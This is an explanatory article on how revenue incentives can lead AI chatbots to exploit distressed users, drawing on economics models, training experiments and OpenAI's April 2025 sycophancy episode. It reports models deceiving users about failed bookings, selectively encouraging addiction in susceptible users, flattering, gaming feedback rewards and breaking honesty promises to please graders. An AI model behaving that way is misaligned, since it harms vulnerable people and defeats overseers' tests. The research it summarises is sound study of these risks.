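# Commercial incentives to exploit emotionally vulnerable users of AI assistants

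## How a user's distress can become revenue

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots that answer questions, draft text and hold conversations on almost any subject. Companion apps, such as Replika, Chai and Character.AI, use similar technology, but their makers sell them as a friend, partner or confidant. People talk to both about grief, loneliness, debt and suicidal thoughts. The firms that run them are funded by subscriptions, paid extras, advertising and investors, and nearly all of that income depends on people continuing to use the product. A firm has an incentive to exploit distressed users whenever it earns more from a choice that leaves them worse off. How often that happens depends a good deal on how the firm charges and what it measures.

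### Vulnerability and exploitation

A vulnerable user is someone whose present circumstances, such as grief, illness, loneliness, debt or crisis, make them especially open to harm from a product. Vulnerability in this sense is a state that can pass, not a type of person. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes in March may write to it about a dead parent in April and be asking for recipes again by the autumn. Gross and van Kolfschooten, in *Advertising to the distressed*, an essay on mental health data in chatbots, likewise worry about the moments at which a person is most vulnerable. A firm therefore cannot rely on a sign-up questionnaire to identify vulnerable users, since the answers will soon be out of date.

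Exploitation means gaining from a person's vulnerability in a way that leaves them worse off by their own considered judgment. Charging a distressed person is not in itself exploitation. Grief counsellors and debt advisers make their living from people in trouble, and a client who looks back and is glad to have paid has not been exploited. Exploitation can also be unintentional. A firm that always ships whichever version of its product keeps people using it longest may profit from its loneliest users even if no one on the staff has thought about them.

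The word "considered" matters here because the same product can help and harm a person at once. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which conversations with such chatbots improved people's mental health while isolating them from other people. A user in that position might sincerely defend the app while most attached to it, then later regret the months spent on it. A housebound person might weigh the same trade-off and accept it, and an outsider's disapproval would not make that exploitation.

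### How many people are concerned

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Gross and van Kolfschooten put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000.

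The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that the estimates "may change materially" because, when a condition is this rare, a detector that catches a useful share of the real cases will also flag many people who are fine. The estimates also leave out most of what makes a person vulnerable in the broader sense. Someone who is recently divorced or behind on the rent may show none of these signs.

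In one study, published in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health (Gawel, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, 2026). According to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026), Israeli psychologists questioned 584 adults in November 2025 who had used a system such as ChatGPT or Gemini in the past year. Of these, 29.3% had ever sought such support, rising to 47% among those in severe psychological distress. The researchers counted a single conversation the same as a daily habit and did not ask whether the chatbot had helped.

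*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England. Only 2.7% said they used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of them were also getting help elsewhere. The two surveys are hard to compare because the Israeli one sampled adults who already used AI, while the English one sampled school students whether or not they used it. Both also depend on people recognising that they were seeking support, and someone whose conversation starts with a work email and drifts into a failing marriage may not see it that way. The finding that matters most for the commercial question is that the more distressed people in the Israeli survey were, the more likely they were to have taken their distress to a chatbot.

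### Four ways of earning

Under a flat subscription, a customer pays the same each month however much they write, while the firm pays for the computing power behind every reply. The most profitable subscribers are therefore those who keep paying but write little, which gives the firm a motive to retain customers rather than to increase the time they spend. OpenAI's own account is consistent with this. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company writes that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it hopes that satisfied users will "subscribe for the long haul". The Decoder, summarising reporting by the *New York Times*, also names daily and weekly return rates as ChatGPT's key measures of success.

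Targeting retention instead of time spent is gentler on users, but it does not remove the incentive to exploit distress. A person may come back every day because the assistant is useful, or because they have come to need it and have withdrawn from other people, and a return rate does not distinguish between the two. A firm can even lose a customer when a user recovers, because someone who subscribed while lonely and has since made friends has less reason to keep paying.

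Credits and paid extras let a firm earn money each time a user wants more, such as another block of messages or a voice or picture from a companion. As long as the price exceeds the cost of supplying these, longer and more intense use is more profitable. The firm's income can then depend on a small number of heavy spenders, as it does in gambling, which gives the firm a reason to learn what makes them spend. If they spend because they are lonely, the firm profits when their loneliness continues.

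Advertisers pay for attention, and they pay more to get it at the right moment. Gross and van Kolfschooten describe how a conversation about insomnia could lead to advertisements for sleep supplements, or one about body image to advertisements for cosmetic procedures. The chatbot's operator could also sort users by how they respond to emotional messages. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the privacy policies they quote support them unevenly. Character.AI's policy mentions tailored advertising, but the quoted passage from ChatGPT's policy covers vendors and service providers, such as hosting companies and payment processors, and does not mention advertisers. Still, the operator of any chatbot that carries advertisements, as ChatGPT has on a trial basis since February 2026, has a clear incentive to use disclosures of distress, because they can indicate what a person might buy and when.

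The last source of money is investment attracted by growth. A young firm may lose money on every user and live on investment, which it attracts by showing that more people use the product each month and that they stay. Such a firm will accept the cost of long conversations, which a subscription business would rather avoid, because it has to show investors engagement (messages sent, minutes spent, days returned). Of the four sources, this one depends least on what users pay, so their unwillingness to pay more does little to limit it. Many firms combine these sources, and the mix can change after people have formed their habits.

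### An invented example

A user's distress can become revenue without anyone planning to target that user. In an invented example, a chatbot has one million users. Two per cent of them, 20,000 people, are in distress and use it for 40 hours a month each, while the other 980,000 use it for 10. The distressed users account for 800,000 of the 10.6 million hours of use each month.

Now the firm tries a change, perhaps a warmer tone or a follow-up question at the end of each reply. It runs an A/B test, which shows the old and new versions to random groups of users and compares their behavior. The change has no effect on most people, but it lengthens distressed users' sessions by half, raising their use from 40 hours a month to 60. Total use rises by 400,000 hours, or 3.8%, and the average user goes from 10.6 hours to 11. If the report on the test gives only averages, its readers see a modest success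 and can't tell that the whole gain came from one user in fifty.

Perhaps more troubling, a change that instead helped the same 20,000 people cut their use by half would appear as a 3.8% loss of hours, and a team judged on hours would have to argue for it despite that loss. The group has even less effect on a return rate, which counts users rather than hours, because they are only 2% of users. A change that stopped 1,000 of them from cancelling would raise the firm's overall monthly retention by a tenth of a percentage point. User feedback training, in which a firm trains a model further to produce replies that users rate well, can similarly build unnoticed effects on a small group into the model itself if the firm looks only at average ratings.

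It is unclear how realistic the 40 hours are. OpenAI's estimates cover users and flagged messages, not hours, so they don't show whether distressed people use ChatGPT more than others do. If distressed people used it no more than anyone else, the same change would add only 1% to total use. The firm would gain less, but the harm would be just as hard to see in the average.

### Why competition need not cure this

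Competition may not stop chatbots from preying on their users. A rival could offer a kinder chatbot, advertise the difference and take the customers, but two economics papers, neither about chatbots, show how this process can fail.

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, ask why firms in competitive markets keep hiding charges that they could reveal for almost nothing. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests who do not think ahead also spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A second hotel then charges $100, makes the extras free, and warns everyone about its competitor. Informed guests still prefer the first hotel, because they can take the $80 room and avoid the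 extras at an inconvenience worth $10, for a total of $90. The second hotel has paid to educate people who then use the knowledge to get a better deal from its rival. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

Hiding the charge can survive competition when the share of customers who are naive, α, is greater than e/p̄, where e is what it costs an informed customer to avoid the extra and p̄ is the most a firm can charge for it. In the hotel example e/p̄ is 10/20, so the threshold is one half. If 60% of guests are naive, extras bring in an average of $12 per guest and the room sells for $88; an informed guest pays a total of $98 and stays. If only 40% are naive, the room sells for $92 and the informed guest's total is $102, so that guest chooses the honest hotel at $100. Under perfect competition, the hotels keep none of the money from extras, which goes to informed guests as a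 cheaper room.

The parallel with chatbots is closest when a free or cheap service makes its money from paid extras. Users who never buy the extras get a good assistant for little money, partly because other users buy many, and they have no reason to switch to a provider that charges everyone the full cost. The parallel is imperfect because Gabaix and Laibson's naive customers overlook a price, while a distressed user may know exactly what another hour costs and still pay for it.

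*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) comes closer to that case. It models borrowers who understand the contract but misjudge themselves. A borrower takes a loan now and repays it in two later instalments. When the first falls due, the borrower gives the burden of the second only a fraction β of the weight it had at signing, and so is tempted to delay payment. A naive borrower overestimates β. Competing lenders respond with a contract that is cheap for anyone who repays at once but expensive for anyone who delays, so the naive borrower signs expecting the cheap schedule and ends up on the expensive one.

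In an invented example, the burden of repaying an amount x is x²/2, β is one half, and lenders have no costs beyond the money they lend. A borrower who knows their own weakness borrows 2 and repays it as 1 and 1, for a net benefit of 1. A naive borrower is offered 3 and expects to clear it with a single early payment of about 1.73, less than they borrowed. When the time comes, they pay 1 and put off the rest, then owe 2, which leaves a net benefit of one half. The lender gets back the 3 it lent and makes no profit. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, the outcome is the same whether the borrower believes β is 0.51 or 1, because the lender sets the penalty at the point where even a slight misjudgment changes the borrower's decision. Competition affects how much the customer can borrow, but the repayment trap is the same under a monopoly.

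People who mean to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes, or to subscribe for a month, misjudge their future use in much the same way. The model cannot show whether their losses are as large, which is an empirical question. But it does give reason to doubt the reassuring idea that only very foolish customers are seriously harmed.

Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers learn, paying fewer avoidable bank fees the longer they have held an account. They add that learning may not end the practice, because new naive customers arrive, experienced ones forget or are distracted, and firms invent new things to hide. The first reason is especially strong when the vulnerability is temporary. A widow may learn to be wary of a companion app, but other people lose a husband or wife every day.

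Customers mostly don't tell hotels or card issuers that they are in distress, so a lender has to infer it from payment records, but a chatbot's operator can read about it in the user's messages. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, study firms that can adjust an offer using outside information about how naive a customer is. They find that this information makes a firm more willing to exploit the customer's mistakes, with or without competition. The same information can also protect people. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun to detect signs of acute distress and pass those conversations to models that apply its safety rules more consistently. Technically, a system that detects distress in order to help differs little from one that detects it in order to sell.

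### Forces in the other direction

Firms also lose money by harming their customers. Gabaix and Laibson cite an earlier argument by Ayres and Nalebuff that companies with high hidden charges are partly short-sighted themselves, and would earn more in the long run from a good reputation. In Gabaix and Laibson's own model, the amount a firm can extract is limited because customers who feel cheated may leave or complain, and the law restricts some charges. Most of an AI assistant's hundreds of millions of users are not in distress, and a reputation for preying on the few who are could cost the company far more than it earns from them.

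Lawsuits add to the pressure. Denver7 reported that a family was suing over ChatGPT's role in a boy's death. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* count of nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI has made changes that a company interested only in engagement would be unlikely to make. In August 2025, it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In October, after work with more than 170 clinicians, it said that replies falling short of its own standards in sensitive conversations had become 65% to 80% less common, by its own measurements.

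These forces work best on harm that outsiders can see. A death leads to a court case and newspaper reports, but a year of evenings lost to a companion app usually leads to neither. The threat of cancellation is weakest with the most dependent users, because someone who cannot bear to stop will not close the account. Most brands would presumably hate to appear beside a conversation about suicide, which gives an operator that sells advertising a reason to keep ads out of it, but a seller of sleep supplements has no such objection to a conversation about lying awake.

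## An experiment in which chatbots learned to single out susceptible users

Training on user feedback can teach a model to treat a small group of users differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) first reported this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a chatbot that already had safety training and rewarded it for simulated thumbs-up ratings. It learned to encourage drug use, theft and gambling among the 2% of users who would reward that, while still treating the other 98% properly.

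The researchers call these users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply can get a good rating from them. The term is narrower than "vulnerable". A bereaved man is vulnerable, but if he gives a thumbs-down when a chatbot urges him to drink, training on his ratings would improve the model.

### The training loop

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta. The model held conversations of one or two exchanges with simulated users. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated the opening situations, about 128,000 in all. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that makes replies like the approved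 ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. The updated model held the next batch of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

The experiment used KTO because it suits the data that firms have. KTO can learn from single replies marked good or bad, which is what a thumbs button yields, whereas many training methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message. The choice of method probably matters little to the result, since an earlier version that trained only on the best-rated conversations produced similar behavior, though more slowly and less reliably.

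The model's replies vary by chance, and each update makes the higher-rated variations more common. The training loop includes no instruction to manipulate anyone.

### What the model learned in four settings

In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or a violent temper, and made clear they wanted to carry on. The model learned to encourage them. One invented user, a pharmacist who spent much of her salary on lottery tickets, asked whether she could sell medicine from the pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to hide it.

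In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, a table or a ticket, and the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In the third setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. In the political setting, the model already tended to agree with the user, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme views.

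Every user in these runs was susceptible, and harmful replies became common within a few rounds. Assuming that all users are susceptible is reasonable for bookings, since nobody can see a hidden error, but much less so for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement they know is bad for them.

### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Each user had a short profile, like the notes kept by a chatbot with a memory feature. Profiles of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging their habits. The other profiles implied independence, and those users rewarded honest and caring advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harm among them and to behave well with the rest. The effect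 showed little sign of weakening as that share shrank further.

One model, trained with 10% susceptible users, answered the same message with opposite advice depending on the user's profile. The message came from Pedro, an invented restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine, who had been clean for three days and was too tired to work. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him that he needed a small hit to get through the week. When the profile described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the model praised his three clean days and warned him against relapse.

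Training produces this pattern because a model scores best when it gives harmful replies only to the users who reward them. Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from the susceptible 2% of users and −1 from everyone else, while a decent reply earns 0. A model that gives harmful replies to everyone averages 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96 per user. If it gives them only to the susceptible 2%, it averages +0.02, slightly more than the 0 it would average by giving everyone decent replies. Nothing offsets this gain, because the other 98% still get decent replies and have no reason to lower their ratings.

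The model does not have to recognize susceptible users perfectly. If it picks out a share h of them and wrongly picks out a share f of everyone else, it averages 0.02h − 0.98f, which is positive whenever h is more than 49 times f. Even a cue that only one susceptible user in ten displays is worth using, provided that fewer than about one in 490 other users display it. The model can therefore miss most susceptible users and still average above zero, as long as it rarely picks out anyone else. As a result, training favors behavior that most users, and most testers, will never see.

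Even an arbitrary cue can be enough for a model to single out susceptible users. In follow-up runs with half the users susceptible, Williams and colleagues replaced the hints about gullibility with a favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned from the original hints, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. It also learned to target susceptible users without profiles when their messages revealed enough. A firm that deleted every mention of vulnerability from its stored profiles could still produce a model that targets vulnerable people.

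Weak cues limit this targeting, however. In another run, susceptible and other users had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Under the scoring above, this behavior scores 0.275 per user when half the users are susceptible, but −0.18 when only 2% are. With so few targets, the model would have to become much more selective or stop. The 2% result therefore depends on a fairly clear cue. Real users may often give one, since people in distress tend to tell a chatbot what is wrong.

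### Remedies and their limits

As a precaution, Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.

Filtering worked better, though unevenly. Before each update, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a strict five-point scale. In one version, they also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. In therapy and politics, the filters removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that remained.

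In the booking setting, filtering changed the form of the deception from inventing bookings to steering users away from making them. The model told a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival that subtitles can be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start. This happened even though the judge could see the failed booking and had instructions that hiding an error from the user was deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole. The ratings still reward manipulation after a filter blocks one form of it, so another form appears.

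Part of the trouble may be that general-purpose judges are bad at this task. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by giving them a company's hidden sales goal and a message from a customer who mentioned, for example, being anxious or short of money. Twelve used the customer's distress or money worries to push the goal. General-purpose judges could tell such replies from ordinary sales talk with at most 62% accuracy on average, when guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained for this reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also read the customer's message, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training. The 15 models were following an instruction and had not learned from ratings, so the study does not repeat the original experiment. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, showed no significant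 targeting of vulnerable customers, which gives some grounds for optimism.

Changing the reward seems more promising than filtering the data. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained newer small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors and persuade a simulated juror. When only persuasion earned a reward, the number of different manipulative or deceptive tactics per case rose by more than a quarter. Against a stubborn juror, invented evidence rose from about one claim per case to more than six. Telling the models which tactics were forbidden and training them beforehand on clean examples both helped at first, but the benefit faded as training went on. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic cut the use of these tactics by more than half, though the models then gained much less in persuasiveness.

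A firm that depends on persuasion or good ratings would have to accept a similar loss. A weakness of the penalty result is that the same judging model assigned the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards, so any manipulation too subtle for it to detect would have gone unpunished and uncounted, as in the booking experiment.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues also ran their trained models through public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, none of which resembles a conversation with a dependent person who wants permission to gamble. One sycophancy test measures whether the model changes its quiz answers when the user suggests wrong ones. Another measures whether its comments on a poem or an argument grow warmer when the user claims to have written it. The toxicity test measures whether the model completes unfinished sentences offensively.

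Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harmful therapy replies continued, so a firm relying on the scores could have concluded that its remedy had worked.

Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They recommend inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, but only the firm that trained it can easily do this. The inspection would also have to examine replies to susceptible users separately.

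### From simulated users to real ones

The experiment is limited because the model was small, the researchers wrote susceptibility into the profiles, and no real person took part. Model size is the least worrying limitation, because the general rise in harmful behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the original. The runs with favorite colors and without profiles partly address the concern about how the researchers marked susceptible users. The lack of real users matters most, because the result depends on some people giving good ratings to replies that harm them.

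Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for replies that could lead people to believe falsehoods, adopt Claude's moral judgments in place of their own, or act against their values. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, while most of those drawn into conspiracy theories expressed no regret. A good rating therefore doesn't reliably show what a user would think on reflection.

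Sharma and colleagues did not test whether vulnerable people gave these ratings, or what would happen to a model trained on the ratings. They found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. If susceptible users were that rare, a cue would have to be about 300 times as common among them as among other users before acting on it would raise a chatbot's score under the scoring above. An outright statement of despair might be distinctive enough, but a faint hint would not.

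Meta has trained a model on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot users would mark with a heart emoji. They then rewarded the chatbot for high scores, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version with the strongest heart reward received 28% more hearts, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also slipped.

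The chatbot began saying goodbye too early, sometimes in every reply, because people often leave a heart as they sign off. This was the clearest sign that it was gaming the reward. Training for approval cut conversations short in this case, so it doesn't always increase engagement.

Han and colleagues did not report how the change affected vulnerable users, so the extra hearts may only reflect a warmer tone. But the conditions for targeting were present. Although only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, Meta's training data contained 100,000 hearts. If susceptible people made up 2% of users and left hearts as often as everyone else, they would have supplied about 2,000 of them. The scoring model's input also included up to ten earlier turns of conversation, which are likely to contain cues to a person's state.

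Rewards based on engagement can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated social media audiences. Engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behavior by 16.3%, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. The models wrote for an audience as a whole, so the study supports the broader claim that such rewards encourage harm but does not show that models single out individuals.

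More capable models may also respond to rewards differently. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 was following its developers' wishes or doing whatever the grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. They took versions of the model from successive stages of training, all before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

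Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. Late in training, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later model's honesty therefore depended far more on what it believed would score well than the earlier model's did. Tests of coding style showed a similar trend.

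Højmark and colleagues did not study distressed users, and safety training might have changed the results. Still, the small model in the therapy experiment needed many rounds of ratings to learn which users would reward bad advice. A model that acts on its beliefs about what earns a good score might only need to infer from one conversation what the user wants to hear.

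## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the same kind of reward taught a small model to encourage addiction. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and current and former employees later described the episode to reporters. These sources agree on most of the events, but it is harder to determine how far a desire for growth caused them.

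### What changed in training

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in one model. During training, separate reward signals score the model's replies on whether they are correct, helpful or safe, and on whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

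The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory, and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding that the model should flatter. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total score, the candid reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Training pushes the model toward flattery once ratings make up more than about 29% of the total.

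The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who enjoy flattery at first but later regret acting on it. It would do less for users who have come to depend on the chatbot, since they may report being satisfied for months.

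### Why the tests did not stop it

Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, but none of the sets the company used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested replies to questions about suicide and health.

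OpenAI then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. In these tests, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. If a model has learned to flatter because people reward flattery, people will tend to rate it highly, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could hardly reveal the problem. The figures also combined everyone in the test, so harm to a small number of distressed users would barely have changed the results.

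People who tried the model by hand were less comfortable with it. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. Three of them said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but OpenAI's wording makes the warning sound vaguer than the employees remember it.

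OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had approved of it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

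### How far growth explains it

In its two accounts, OpenAI never mentions revenue or growth, but it confirms that it looks at patterns of use in its A/B tests and that users' approval decided the launch. The evidence for the specific measures is testimony from four employees, who told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the released version, known internally as HH, had stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

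Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described on the record how OpenAI came to measure usage. In early 2023, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues, who were used to judging their work by how impressive the research was, asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

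OpenAI says publicly that it does not judge success by time spent. That is consistent with everything the employees described, but it is a weak defense of this decision, because the measure that favored HH was the return rate, which OpenAI openly tracks. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the aim is "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. In April 2025, however, the company had no launch test that could distinguish useful replies from flattering ones.

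Commercial aims explain the decision to release the update better than they explain the fault in training. An organization with no interest in revenue might also have trained on thumbs-up ratings and missed the resulting sycophancy, especially if it had no test for it. But once testers had doubts, someone had to weigh those doubts against user approval and daily use, and a company under pressure to grow had a reason to give approval and use a lot of weight. The quick withdrawal is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, since a company that cared only about how often users returned would have been tempted to keep HH. However, public ridicule also gave the company a reason to withdraw it.

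OpenAI's choice of a replacement for HH damages its case more than HH itself does. The company went back to a version from late March, called GG internally, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had acknowledged in a post that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. So a sycophantic model, though less extreme than HH, remained the default after the scandal had passed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this to the model's ability rather than its hold on lonely users, but some of the harm still fell on those users.

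OpenAI also had earlier warnings about heavy use. Its safety researchers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show which came first, since lonely people may write more. The version of the investigation on the MIT Media Lab's website adds that the researchers thought of prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and nothing came of the idea for months.

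Some OpenAI staff had worried about this years before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, employees argued in memos and messages over whether to allow it, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", though this is one participant's judgment in hindsight.

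The clearest evidence of a growth target dates from after the update. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He warned that the company was facing its worst competitive pressure yet and said the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. These documents show that six months after the flattery scandal, managers saw users' cooler response to the safer model as a commercial problem. They cannot explain the decision made in April, and a target for daily users is not an order to weaken safeguards.

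### Users who wanted the old model back

That safer model was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Briefly's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* recounts that the company at first announced it would shut down all its previous models. Many users protested that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and some told the company they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and made GPT-5 warmer. In October, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and users gained a choice of personalities. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

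Critics can read the protests as a sign of dependence that the product had created, while defenders can read them as adults asking for something they valued. The protests are also a misleading commercial signal for a firm, because people who are glad to be rid of a flattering chatbot have little reason to campaign against its return.

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why people keep using chatbots. Their small study included 18 adults in the United States who already used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. Over six months, all 18 gave an initial interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a closing interview. Most had started with tasks such as work or school assignments and gradually moved on to private matters. One noticed the change only when they wondered why a conversation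 had been so upsetting.

Participants valued the chatbot as a cheap, nonjudgmental listener that was always available. One could not afford $200 for therapy, and another did not want to wear out friends by complaining. They also described dependence and one-sided agreement, and many kept using it despite knowing the risks. One said they wished they had a person to talk to instead. Someone in that position might reasonably conclude that the chatbot was better than nothing, so it is hard to say whether it left them worse off without knowing what other help they could have had.

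Vecchione and colleagues argue that accountability should shift from individual replies and crisis responses to the design of chatbots and the incentives behind it. Their interviews support the claim that people come to rely on chatbots gradually and because they lack alternatives. The interviews cannot establish that firms design for engagement at users' expense, because participants do not know how a company trained its model, so the researchers draw on other work for that claim. The study also does not measure how common reliance on chatbots is, because it recruited only people who already relied on them, through flyers, TikTok and community networks.

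### Changes for distressed users

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including sycophancy, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus. At the time, its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The company has since started to do so.

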